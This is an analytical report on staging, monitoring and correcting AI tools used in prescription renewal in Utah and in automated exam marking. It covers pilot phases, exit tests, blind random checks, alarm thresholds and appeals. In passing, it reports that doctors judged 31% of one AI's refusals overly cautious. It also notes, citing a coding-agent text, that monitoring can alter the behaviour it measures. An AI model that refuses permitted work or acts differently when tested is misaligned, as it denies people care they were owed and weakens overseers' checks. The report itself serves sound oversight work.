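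In Utah, the stages of several medical pilots depend on the number of patients. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that renews prescriptions a clinician has already written. State law normally allows only licensed prescribers to renew prescriptions, but a state office can temporarily relax such rules for a test. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lasts twelve months and has three phases. The table compares these phases with those of two later pilots.

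| Pilot | Medicines | A doctor reviews before issue | A doctor reviews afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 192 common drugs, renewals only | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Legion | Psychiatric drugs, renewals only | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample each month |
| Nolla | Eight acne creams and gels, including new prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients | At least 10% of prescriptions each month |

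Doctronic's agreement has doctors review renewals for 250 patients in total, and *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the same figure. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) relayed a report that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. The list of drugs has nine classes, so a review by class would cover 2,250 prescriptions. Under the agreement, 250 patients are spread over 192 drugs. Most will probably need common ones, so a rarely used drug could enter the second phase before a doctor has reviewed any renewals of it. An exam board would make the same mistake if it counted answers for the whole paper without checking that each question had enough.

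#### Who decides that a phase has gone well

Doctronic's agreement lists what the company will measure, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no pass marks. The omission became awkward in April 2026, when 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board signed a letter asking for the pilot to be suspended. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a doctor was still approving every renewal. It added that Doctronic must demonstrate "consistent safety" before the next phase and that the state could change or cancel the pilot.

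The refusal was reasonable for the first phase. But the medical board was worried about a later phase, when the AI would renew prescriptions without a doctor, and "consistent safety" doesn't specify what result would prevent that. The board is only advisory, so it cannot insist on a number.

Legion's pilot is better in this respect because it states in advance what counts as failure. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, doctors must agree with more than 98% of the AI's decisions on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. The first threshold is loose for psychiatric drugs. It allows four disagreements, and a tool with four in 250 could still have a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

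Doctronic's early results would not have met that standard. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two doctors thought the renewal was appropriate.

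The 97% is a poor measure for an exit test. If second doctors review only the cases where the first one objected, their opinions can turn a failure into a success but never the reverse. Even the 91% may overstate the AI's performance. The reviewing doctors were Doctronic's own physicians, and they may have deferred to the AI because they judged its recommendations using the medical history it had collected. The state has since started an independent review.

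The doctors also found 31% of the AI's refusals overly cautious, and one of Doctronic's founders said that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients, but if the company tunes the system after 200 patients, those 200 cases are evidence about the earlier version, and the count should start again.

Utah seems to have learned from the dispute. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and that a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two more companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also added outside evaluators. Written approval is better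 than a phase that ends automatically at the 250th patient, because someone has to look at the results and sign the decision.

Nolla's patient numbers are still small for what its AI does. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes a service for mild to moderate acne. The side effects of creams are usually minor, which is a good argument for a short first phase. But starting a treatment involves making a diagnosis, while a renewal relies on one that a clinician has already made. A hundred patients are enough to show whether the AI often misjudges acne, but probably too few to show whether it does so for people with dark skin.

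### Evidence that arrives in phases

A developer can also gather the evidence in phases, and the order then matters. LanguageCert, which runs English tests for university applicants, has planned three phases for its essay-scoring program. *Operational Validation Evidence for the LANGUAGECERT Automated Writing Scoring System* (Coniam, Lampropoulou and Megaritis, 2025) reports on the first, which compared the program's scores with the final human scores of 2,394 test takers on two writing tasks. The second will compare the program with several independent markers to show how precise it is. The third will look for unfairness to particular groups.

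The researchers set three criteria in advance: a correlation above 0.80 between program and human scores, serious discrepancies on fewer than 10% of scripts, and acceptable results from a statistical model of how markers behave. The program passed, with correlations of 0.87 and discrepancies on about 1.5% of scripts.

Their own table of averages shows that the program pulled scores towards the middle, by a few marks at the extremes, which these tests can miss. Human markers gave scores up to the maximum of 32 on both tasks, but the program never gave more than 28 on the first or 27 on the second. It also never gave less than 4, although human scores went down to 1 and 2. This barely affects the correlation, but an excellent writer who needs 30 for her course could not get it from this program.

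Coniam and colleagues state that the first phase is not a complete validation. Studying precision and fairness later is harmless during a silent trial, but if the tool already affects results, candidates it treats unfairly will receive their scores before anyone checks. An authorising body should therefore require precision and fairness results before any stage in which the tool's output can become the result.

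### Limiting the numbers

Limiting how widely a tool is used at each stage reduces the harm from any fault that the tests miss. Ofqual, England's exam regulator, proposed a limit of this kind for on-screen exams in December 2025. Under *Regulating on-screen assessment* (2025), each of the four exam boards could submit up to two new on-screen qualifications in GCSEs, AS and A levels. None could be in a subject with more than 100,000 entries a year, which rules out GCSE maths and English. Ofqual would have to approve each new qualification, and it would review the limit in light of how the first ones went.

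The proposal concerns on-screen exams, however they are marked, but its two limits would also suit marking tools. Limiting the number of qualifications keeps the regulator's workload manageable. Excluding the largest subjects means a failure would affect thousands of pupils instead of hundreds of thousands. Ofqual also says smaller-scale use would let exam boards build capability and gather evidence before wider change.

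Any first use of a new method is partly an experiment, whatever it is called, and it is safer to admit this and measure the results properly. Ofqual, however, says the first on-screen exams will not be pilots, and its chief regulator told MPs that no qualification can be an "experiment", according to Schools Week. Pupils do need to be able to trust their results, and a board can promise that no candidate's grade will depend on an unproven method without a reliable check.

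If the board limits a stage to 10,000 candidates from large city schools, it will protect everyone else from faults in the tool but learn nothing about how it performs for them. The board should draw the group at random from all the schools within the scope.

### What stages cost

Each stage delays any good the tool can do. In Utah, all but five counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county, according to the proposal attached to Doctronic's agreement. Patients who can't get a renewal may stop taking their medicine. Doctronic's founder attributes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicines, and about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions. During the pilot's first phase, a doctor still has to approve each renewal, so it saves doctors little time.

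These are a company's figures, and it isn't clear how many of the deaths faster renewals would prevent. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that the state had no robust evidence of benefits, because the state had scheduled most measurements of benefits for later phases. The state should have measured waiting times and missed doses from the first day, because nobody can judge whether a phase is too long without knowing what patients lose while it lasts.

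Moving in stages also costs money, because people and the tool both do the same work. Based on the estimated savings, three more years of human scoring would have cost Texas $45 million to $60 million. The delay might have avoided some of the opposition that followed, including a lawsuit by a group of districts that argued AI scoring had made the tests less valid. The Austin Chronicle quotes one critic, DeMatthews, who thinks the dispute is "fundamentally about public trust". But the districts also objected to changes in how the state grades schools, and a slower introduction would not have settled that.

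If the invented board ran a silent trial for a whole summer, 7,500 serious examiner errors that the tool could have caught would go uncorrected, so more than 7,000 candidates would receive at least one wrong mark. Caution about the tool would then mean accepting the current system's faults, which are just as real to candidates as the tool's would be.

The board can avoid most of this drawback by keeping the silent trial short and using its results. If the tool passes after a week, the board can compare the marks the tool gave during the trial with the examiners' marks, so that candidates in the trial get the same check as everyone else before results day.

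Progress through the higher levels should be slower, because the tool's errors at those levels can end up in candidates' results. But a stage is worth running only if its outcome could change the decision. If the sample is so small that good and bad tools would both pass, extending the stage adds delay and double marking without protecting anyone.

### The board's timetable

The board starts with a one-week silent trial, then uses the tool for checking during the rest of this summer. A panel of four or five senior examiners could mark 3,000 answers from the trial twice within the week, which would take about 100 hours of work in total.

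Before the board considers moving the tool to advising, it runs an experiment in winter on past answers, so no candidate's result is at risk. A hundred examiners each mark 300 answers with the tool's mark on the screen, at the pace the board intends to set in summer. On six of the 300, the board replaces the tool's mark with one wrong by at least 2. If the examiners overrule fewer than three-quarters of these planted errors, the tool stays at checking. Going by the mammography experiment, this is the most likely outcome, and the board should budget for it.

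| Level and earliest date | Entry evidence | Limit on numbers | Shortest duration | Exit test | Power to step back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial, this summer | The tool has passed the test on past answers, and each centre has passed its acceptance check | 100,000 answers from 10,000 candidates | One week | At most 20 serious errors in 3,000 answers, and no more than 6% of answers needing a second examiner | Any centre manager can end the trial |
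| Checking, this summer | The tool has passed the silent trial | All 100,000 candidates, with up to 60,000 answers for second examiners | Two summers | In 3,000 answers each summer, the final marks contain no more than half as many serious errors as the examiners' first marks | The senior examiner can return the tool to silent trial |
| Advising, third summer | Examiners have overruled at least 75% of planted errors | 10,000 candidates, chosen at random | One summer | In 10,000 answers from each arrangement, no more serious errors than under checking | The senior examiner can return to checking |
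| Deciding routine cases, fourth summer | At most 4 serious errors in 10,000 routine answers, no group treated worse, and Ofqual's written agreement | 10,000 candidates, with examiners marking a random tenth of routine answers | Two summers | The same error limit each summer, on live answers | The senior examiner or the outside reviewer can return all marking to examiners |
| Sole use, no date | A change in Ofqual's rule, and the same error limit on the difficult answers that examiners used to mark | 10,000 candidates in the first summer | Two summers before any increase | None, but the director decides each year whether to continue | The senior examiner or the outside reviewer can return all marking to examiners |

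The silent trial has a limit of 6% because the board has enough second examiners for 60,000 answers. If the tool would send them more than that, the board needs to know before marking peaks.

The present authorisation covers only the silent trial and this summer's checking. Passing an exit test allows the director to consider a new authorisation for the next level, but does not oblige her to sign it. If the supplier changes the tool partway through a stage, the stage starts again.

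## Monitoring the tool in use

Each stage in the board's timetable ends with a test, but a fault can begin on any day between tests. A scanner can go out of focus, the supplier can alter a safety filter, or candidates can start tailoring their answers to the tool. Monitoring means collecting figures regularly so that somebody notices such a change in time to act.

Hospitals have used AI tools for longer than exam boards, but many have no plan for monitoring them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US medical regulator, the FDA, included a plan for surveillance after deployment.

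### What to watch

The invented board can watch six signals.

| Signal | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs, such as answer length, legibility and the share of rejected scans | A change in the candidates or the equipment, on the same day | Whether the marks are right |
| Outputs, such as the average mark and the number of flagged answers | A sudden change in the marks | Whether the tool, the examiners or the candidates changed |
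| Errors, found by comparison with reference marks | How often the tool is wrong | Rare faults, unless the sample is very large |
| Results for each group | A fault that affects some candidates more than others | Much about small groups without extra checks |
| Human overrides, where a person rejects the tool's mark or flag | Kinds of answer on which people and the tool disagree | Whether people who agree have thought about it or are deferring to the tool |
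| Complaints and appeals | Faults that nobody thought to look for, and what they cost candidates | The error rate, because people who complain are not typical |

This summer, the board can detect a problem fastest by counting the answers the tool flags because its mark differs from the examiner's by at least 2. If the tool's rate of serious errors rose from 0.5% to 1%, it would flag about 250 more of the 50,000 answers marked each day. Chance alone moves the count by about 30 or 40, so the board would notice the rise on the first day, but it couldn't tell from the count whether the tool or the examiners had got worse.

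A fall in detections can also mislead. *Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (2025) describes software that detects memorised template answers in an English test. After its release, the detection rate fell steadily. The developers doubted that test takers had stopped using templates, and recent answers and social media posts confirmed that they had switched to new ones. Each new version brought a spike in detections and then another decline. Staff check a sample of flagged answers by hand, which protects honest test takers but can't find the templates the software misses.

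Ofqual mentions possible oversight in which experts would monitor only the statistical properties of the marks. This would be weak on its own, because the statistics would look normal even if the tool gave the right number of 4s to the wrong candidates.

#### A fault that a teacher found

In Massachusetts, software scores the essays in the state tests and people rescore 10% of them. According to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a temporary technical fault led to wrong scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays. A teacher in Lowell reported the problem in mid-July, after the state had sent preliminary results to districts. One of her school's essays had received 0 out of 7, and a district official thought it deserved 6.

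If the human check was a random tenth, it should have included about 140 of the affected essays. But they would have been less than 0.2% of the 75,000 essays checked, and ordinary disagreements between program and human scores are far more common. In Texas, for example, the two were more than a point apart on 7% to 13% of randomly checked essays, depending on the question and the criterion. A fault this small is easy to miss in an overall error rate. The board should also sort its results by question, scanning centre and hour, since a temporary fault may stand out in the batch it affected.

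Complaints can also show the consequences of an error. The Longview News-Journal reports that at one Dallas high school, rescoring raised the scores on 22 of the 59 tests the district had chosen to submit, and moved seven students from a fail to a pass.

### Why the check must be random and blind

To find out how often the tool is wrong, the board has to compare the tool's marks with reference marks on a random sample of answers. Checking only the answers on which the tool has low confidence would overstate the error rate, because errors are more frequent there.

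Figures from Texas suggest that a board that checked only low-confidence answers could miss most of the errors. The Texas Education Agency reports that on short-answer questions in spring 2024, the program and the human scorer disagreed on 12.9% of the random sample and 27.5% of the low-confidence answers. At the first rate, 1,000 typical answers would include about 129 disagreements. Around 181 of the answers would be low-confidence, and they would account for about 50 of the disagreements. The other 79, or roughly 60%, would be on answers the board didn't check. This calculation is rough because it uses averages across questions and counts disagreements of any size, including those where the human scorer was wrong. If an update caused more errors on answers the program scored confidently, the results of the board's check might not change at all.

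The people who mark the random sample must not see the tool's mark. For AI models that grade clinical text, *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) recommends random review of cases the model did not flag, by reviewers who don't know its verdict. Suppose serious errors in the board's sample rise from 10 to 20, but the checkers can see the tool's marks and accept half of its errors. They will report 10, and the board will conclude that nothing has changed.

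A second AI tool would be cheaper than senior examiners, but it may miss the same errors as the first. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe an evaluation in which AI judges and physicians rated advice from a children's medicine system. The AI judges agreed with one another more than with the physicians. When asked for a simple pass or fail, they passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

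The board should also keep the sample away from anyone who adjusts the tool. In Texas, the supplier used about 29% of the randomly checked short answers to retrain and test its program, then reported its performance on the whole random sample. This seems to have done little harm, because agreement was about the same on the answers held back from training, but the practice could hide a decline in performance. *Using Sampling to Estimate and Improve Performance of Automated Scoring Systems* (2021) proposes a cleaner method, with one sample of answers for human marking and a separate one for estimating performance.

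### Planted cases and targeted checks

A planted case is an answer whose correct mark the board already knows, sent to the tool among live answers. The board can reuse the 300 ordinary answers from its acceptance check and send them every morning. No examiner has to mark them again, so the result is ready within minutes. Because the answers never change, any change in their marks must come from the system.

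| Check | How the board chooses answers | What it does best | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random double marking | By lot from all live answers | Estimates the error rate | Rare faults, and any fault until the human marks come back |
| Targeted check | By a known risk, such as low confidence or a score near a pass mark | Finds the most errors, or the most harmful ones, per hour of work | Errors outside the chosen group |
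| Planted cases | From old answers with agreed marks | Detects a change in the tool quickly | Faults that appear only with new questions or new kinds of answer |

Abou Mrad and colleagues argue for using both fixed and fresh cases, because fixed cases can't show whether a tool is still reliable on the cases it now receives.

Planted answers should reach the tool in the same form as live ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that monitoring can alter the behaviour it measures, and describes removing any wording that would identify test prompts as tests.

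The board can plant answers for its second examiners too. Ofqual says monitoring should cover the whole marking process, including how well people and AI work together. The tool helps little if it flags the right answers but tired second examiners confirm the wrong marks.

Targeted checks put human effort where an error matters most. In December 2025, Texas began to rescore essays automatically if a student's total was within one point of the next performance level, according to the Texas Education Agency's notice *Updated December 2025 STAAR Administration Reporting Events*. This is a sensible use of scorers' time because a single point can change the outcome for those students. However, the agency can't estimate the program's error rate from these rescores, and they are likely to miss students whose scores are too high.

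### Working out an alarm

Suppose the tool made 15 serious errors in the 3,000 answers of the silent trial, and the board treats this 0.5% as the normal rate. The board then marks 50,000 answers a day with the tool for 20 days and checks a random 1% of them, or 500 a day and 10,000 in all. Two senior examiners mark each sampled answer blind, which takes about 17 hours a day between them.

At the normal error rate, the board expects to find 2 or 3 serious errors a day. Daily counts this small vary too much to reveal a moderate change in the rate, so the board combines the results from four days. That gives 2,000 checks and about 10 expected errors.

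The board sets the alarm at 17 errors in a four-day window. If the error rate has not changed, chance alone will produce 17 or more in about 3% of windows. If the rate has doubled, the expected number is 20, and the alarm will sound about 78% of the time. By then the board will have marked 200,000 answers, and the tool will have made about 2,000 serious errors instead of the usual 1,000. This summer the extra errors will mostly waste second examiners' time, because examiners' marks stand.

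A lower threshold would catch more faults but also cause more false alarms. With a threshold of 14, the alarm would catch a doubling about 93% of the time. It would also sound falsely in about 14% of windows, or at least once in roughly half of all summers, and staff would soon stop taking it seriously.

The board can add a one-day alarm for severe faults.

| Alarm | False alarms from a healthy tool | Chance of catching a doubled rate | Chance of catching a fivefold rate |
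|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or more errors in one day's 500 checks | At least one in about 8% of summers | 13% | 93% |
| 17 or more errors in four days' 2,000 checks | At least one in about 13% of summers | 78% | Nearly 100% |

Together they would sound falsely in at most about one summer in five, which seems acceptable.

All these figures depend on the normal rate, which the board knows only roughly. After 15 errors in 3,000 answers, the tool's true rate could be as high as 0.8%. At that rate, the tool would set off the four-day alarm in about 43% of windows even when working normally. The board may therefore need to revise the normal rate after the first week. The reviewer from outside the project should approve any revision, because a manager could otherwise dismiss a genuine alarm by calling the higher rate normal.

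The board could halve the delay by checking 2% of answers, which would double the work but give it 2,000 checks in two days. It also needs the human marks back promptly, because the tool marks another 50,000 answers with each day's delay. Texas had trouble getting human scores back in time. When the supplier retrained the program a few days after testing ended, the supplier could use human scores for only 6% of the randomly checked essays on the tenth-grade question.

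### Checking small groups

Suppose 2% of the board's candidates are visually impaired and type their answers. They write 20,000 of the million answers, so a random 1% check will include about 200 of them. At the normal rate, the board should expect one serious error in those 200 over the whole summer.

The board can learn almost nothing from one error. Even if the tool were four times as likely to make a serious error on these candidates' answers, the expected number of serious errors would be only 4. An alarm set at 4 errors would miss this increase about 43% of the time, and the result would arrive after marking was over.

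The board therefore needs to check more of the group's answers. Checking one in ten would give it 2,000 checks and let it use the same alarm at 17. The extra 1,800 checks would take two examiners about 60 hours in total. The checks would still take all summer to produce a result, so the board should also compare the group's daily share of flagged answers with everyone else's.

Texas had less need for extra sampling because the groups it reported on were large. Black students, the smallest group, supplied 12.5% of the answers in the random check, or more than 115,000. Every question met the state's criteria for students as a whole, but one two-point question failed them for boys and one failed them for students still learning English.

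Extra checks on one group distort the overall error rate unless the board corrects for them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the general point that estimates from such a sample must be weighted to match the real mix of cases. If the tool makes serious errors on 2% of the group's answers and 0.5% of the rest, the board will find about 89 errors in 11,800 checks, a rate of 0.75%. But the group writes only 2% of all answers, so the true overall rate is 0.53%.

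### Control charts and cumulative sums

A control chart plots a figure over time, with limits that show how far it normally varies. A result outside the limits suggests a particular cause to investigate. Factories have long used these charts, and *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal to apply them to medical AI.

Control chart limits are often set three standard deviations from the average. For the board's 500 daily checks, the average is 2.5 errors and the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the upper limit is about 7.2. The one-day alarm at 8 errors is therefore an ordinary control chart rule.

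This kind of chart judges each day separately, so it can miss a small rise that lasts. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, carries the excess forward. The board chooses a daily allowance between the normal number of errors and the number it wants to detect, such as 4, and updates a running total every day:

> new total = old total + today's errors − 4, or 0 if the result is negative

The alarm sounds when the total reaches 5. Suppose the tool gets worse on the third day.

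| Day | Serious errors found | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 6 | 5 (alarm) |

No day reaches 8 errors, and the first four days total 16, just below the four-day alarm threshold. A board that starts a new count every four days would have to wait until day 8 for an alarm, whereas the CUSUM triggers one on day 5.

With these settings, a healthy tool would set off the CUSUM in about 6% of summers, half as often as the four-day alarm. But the CUSUM would catch a doubled rate within four days only about 55% of the time, and within eight days about 86% of the time. Lowering the alarm level would speed up detection but cause more false alarms.

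Most published tests of CUSUM on AI tools are simulations or use old data. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) tracked measures such as the share of cancers a program detected in each batch. Halfway through, the researchers changed the proportion of patients from one group to see whether the chart would detect the change. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review, describes a similar study with two sets of COVID-19 sound recordings. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose a CUSUM of how often clinicians disagree with an AI judge on audited cases. This is close to what the board needs, but they don't report having tried it.

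Reports from live use are rarer. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, itself a simulation, found only a few. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) also found few accounts of practical experience when the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, increased its monitoring of the 17 imaging algorithms it was using. The board should therefore draw the CUSUM chart this summer without acting on it, then decide whether it would have helped.

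### When the truth comes late or never

A panel of examiners can agree the right mark for an answer within a day or two, but other assessments take longer to check. If software predicts whether an applicant will finish a three-year degree, the university must wait three years to learn whether the prediction was right, and by then it may have replaced the software. Meanwhile, it can monitor first-year results if it has evidence that they predict who finishes.

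Sometimes nobody finds out that an AI tool has made a mistake. If software reports a chest X-ray as normal when it shows a small tumour, and no radiologist looks at it, the hospital may hear nothing for a year, or the patient may go elsewhere. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* points out that hospitals can no longer rely on their usual audits of disagreements once radiologists stop reporting these images. It suggests that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software called normal. Incident reports are unlikely to be enough, because staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

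Risk scores are harder to monitor because the score can change the outcome it predicts. Suppose a hospital's software gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of getting worse, so nurses watch them closely and only 20 get worse. The extra care may have protected the other 20 who were expected to get worse, but it also makes the score look twice as high as it should be. If the developer lowers the scores to match the 20% rate, similar patients will get less care next year.

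A tool can also look accurate because officials check only the cases it flags. If investigators examine only the benefit claims that software flags, all the fraud they find will be among those claims. The Deployment Phase Activity Booklet from The Alan Turing Institute asks project teams whether any feedback loop is free from reinforcing existing biases. A team can't answer this from flagged claims alone, so it should also have investigators examine a random sample of unflagged claims, without telling them which claims the software flagged.

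Random checks of this kind aren't always possible. A parole board can't release prisoners at random to see who reoffends, and it never learns what a prisoner it kept in prison would have done if released. It can record every score and the action that followed, then compare people with similar scores whom officials treated differently. But officials usually had reasons for treating them differently, so the comparison may mislead. Experts can also assess the case files without seeing the scores. Comparing their assessments with the scores shows whether a score was reasonable given the evidence, but not whether the prediction was right.

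If an authorising body can't find out how often a tool is wrong, it should say so in the authorisation and limit the tool to a role in which a person makes her own judgement before seeing the tool's score.

### Who reads the figures

Somebody must be accountable for watching the figures, because a dashboard open to everyone can easily go unread. A process for stepping in when a key indicator crosses a preset threshold is just as necessary, and the Alan Turing Institute's booklet includes a question on whether the team has one.

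Texas's supplier, Cambium, sent the state agency four reports every day during testing. They covered the share of answers sent to human scorers, the program's performance on the random sample, its agreement with human scorers for each reason an answer was sent to them, and its performance on low-confidence answers. Daily reports suit a test window of less than two weeks. The weakness is that Cambium calculated the results for its own program, although another company, Pearson, provided data from the human scoring. The invented board should receive the raw marks and do the calculations itself.

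Somebody should also read the tool's errors, not just count them. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a low-stakes system where people labelled about 300 cases a week. The AI judge's agreement with people stayed within the normal range throughout a large trial, but the weekly reading repeatedly revealed kinds of failure that could not have been detected from the agreement scores alone. In an exam, a senior examiner reading the errors might notice that four of the week's ten involved answers about magnets.

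| Reader | What they read | How often |
|---|---|---|
| The board's analyst | Inputs, outputs, flagged answers, planted cases and the day's error count | Every morning |
| Senior examiner | Every answer on which the tool made a serious error, and complaints about marks | Twice a week |
| Reviewer from outside the project | Error totals, control charts and results for each group | Twice a week, and on the day of any alarm |
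| Director of assessment | The reviewer's summary | Weekly, and on the day of any alarm |

The supplier is not in the table because it should see results only after the reviewer has recorded them. It may then help to explain an error, but it can't choose the sample or decide which marks are right. The authorisation puts the arrangement in these words:

Each day the reviewer from outside the project draws 500 answers at random from those the tool has marked, and 20 from those it has passed to examiners. The reviewer also draws enough extra answers for the summer's check to include at least 2,000 from every group in the annex. Two senior examiners mark each answer by the end of the next day without seeing any other mark, and a third settles disagreements. If there are 8 serious errors in one day's 500 answers, or 17 in the 2,000 drawn over four days, the analyst reports an alarm to the director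 and the reviewer the same day. The stop conditions then determine whether use continues. Only the reviewer may approve a change to the normal error rate. Nobody may use the checked answers to train or adjust the tool.

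## Correcting wrong results

A random check tells the invented board how often marks are wrong, but it corrects only the answers in the sample. Suppose the final marks on 0.5% of the board's million answers are seriously wrong. That is the most the checking stage's exit test would allow if examiners make serious errors on 1 answer in 100. There would be 5,000 such errors, and a 1% sample would find about 50 of them. The authorisation therefore needs a procedure for correcting results, including the results of people who never complain:

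1. The board tells candidates that it used the tool.
2. It gives each candidate a reason for her mark that she can contest.
3. Someone who has not seen the tool's mark reviews the answer.
4. The board corrects the result and, where it can, the consequences.
5. It carries out a look-back review, a search for everyone else affected by the same fault.
6. It tells those who relied on the wrong result.
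7. It reports the error to the authorising body.

### Notice and reasons

People rarely challenge a process they don't know about. In Texas, requests to rescore written answers in reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 two years later, according to KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026). Allison Matney, director of the Texas Center for School Accountability, attributed the increase to greater awareness of automated scoring and the review process.

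The notice should explain what the tool did, because a general statement such as "We use AI to improve marking" does not help a candidate. The board could print this on the results slip: "An examiner marked all your answers. Software also marked questions 1 to 10, to help us find mistakes. Its marks do not count towards your result."

A candidate can contest a reason if it refers to her answer and the mark scheme. Suppose she gets 2 marks out of 4 for explaining why a metal spoon feels colder than a wooden one. If the board tells her that she earned marks for saying metal conducts heat away from the hand, but none for comparing it with wood, she can point to the comparison in her last line. If the board tells her only that "the software was 87% confident", she has nothing specific to challenge. Examiners can't write a million explanations, but they can tick the credited points on screen as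 they mark.

Schools in England can already see marked scripts and mark schemes before deciding whether to ask for a review, and Ofqual's guide for schools and colleges (2026) requires boards to give reasons for the outcome. However, most boards accept requests only from schools. A pupil whose school refuses to ask can appeal, but the school decides the appeal.

### Who should review the mark

A reviewer who sees a wrong mark may stay too close to it. Wonkhe's *AI marking could cost universities their get out of jail free card* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers. The researchers showed them student work with a mark of 5 out of 10 that was either too harsh or too generous, and told them that either a colleague or an AI had given it. When the mark was too harsh, teachers who thought it came from an AI ended up 22% further from the right mark than those who thought it came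 from a colleague. When it was too generous, the two groups corrected it equally well. This is a problem for appeals against AI marks, because most people who appeal think their mark is too low.

Under Ofqual's rules, the reviewer must have had no part in the original marking but must consider the original mark, so the review isn't blind. For questions with a range of acceptable answers, she may change the mark only if it was unreasonable, for example because no properly trained marker could have given it. This limit is sensible because, if every review were a fresh marking, a candidate just below a grade boundary could ask for one in the hope of getting a more generous examiner.

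The invented board can follow Ofqual's rules and still hide the tool's mark from the reviewer. This summer the original mark is always an examiner's, so the reviewer can see it without seeing the tool's. If the tool later decides routine cases, the original mark in those cases will be the tool's, so the reviewer should record her own mark before seeing it and then apply Ofqual's test.

### Why appeals miss most errors

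Schools asked for reviews of 2.9% of GCSE, AS and A-level component entries in summer 2025, according to Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025). A component is usually one exam paper. If the invented board reviews 3% of its answers, and wrong marks are no more likely than right ones to be reviewed, it will check 30,000 answers and find 150 of the 5,000 serious errors, leaving 4,850 uncorrected.

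Some candidates and teachers can recognise a wrong mark, so the real number would be higher. If wrongly marked answers were five times as likely to be reviewed as the average answer, the board would find 750 of them. It would find half of all wrongly marked answers only if they were about 17 times as likely to be reviewed. That is impossible if most of the errors favour candidates, because hardly anyone challenges a mark for being too high.

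Schools also have little reason to challenge a mark that is wrong but doesn't affect a grade. The GCSE grade they challenged most often in 2025 was a 3. Ofqual suggests this is probably because pupils need a 4 for many courses and jobs. Few cases go beyond the first review. Schools Week reports that formal appeals in 2024–25 covered 0.03% of results and changed 715 grades.

#### Fees and unequal use

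Exam boards in England may charge for reviews. Tes' *Revealed* (2025) reports that the boards waive the fee if the mark changes, but a school leaders' representative quoted in the article says that schools pay unless the grade changes. The difference affects many schools, since reviews in summer 2025 changed 37% of the GCSE component marks they checked but only 24% of the challenged grades.

Tes also commissioned a survey of more than 5,500 secondary teachers. In the most deprived areas, 38% said their school paid for reviews, compared with 6% at private schools, where parents are much more likely to pay. A school that pays has less to spend on other things if the review fails. Ofqual told Tes it had no figures on how many requests came from each type of school.

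Older figures suggest that independent schools use reviews more. Tes reported that in 2016, independent schools in England requested reviews for 8.1% of their GCSE entries and academies for 5.5%. It also reported that after Scotland's exam authority introduced fees of £10 to £40, independent schools appealed 7.4% of results and council-run schools 2.5%. If errors were equally common in both kinds of school and neither could tell which results were wrong, independent schools' pupils would have errors corrected about three times as often. The fee may not be the main cause, because independent schools may have more staff time to read scripts or more pupils close to a grade they need.

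Free reviews would remove one source of inequality, but they could add a lot of work. If requests doubled to 60,000 answers and each took five minutes, reviewers would spend an extra 2,500 hours. That is about 15% of the time examiners need to mark all one million answers at 60 an hour. The invented board accepts this extra work while the tool is new, because a complaint may reveal a fault that its own checks have missed. If the work proves too much, the board could limit free reviews to disadvantaged pupils, whose reviews the same representative's association wants the government to fund.

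#### Whether marks may go down

A review in England can lower a mark as well as raise it. About 26% of reviewed GCSE component marks rose in summer 2025 and 11% fell, but boards lowered only 230 of the 243,150 grades that schools had challenged. Schools probably choose candidates just below a boundary, who can lose several marks without dropping a grade.

Texas never lowers a score on review. This encourages people to request reviews, but it leaves scores that are found to be too high uncorrected. A student with an undeserved grade can take a college place from somebody else, and an undeserved pass in a nursing test on drug doses could endanger patients.

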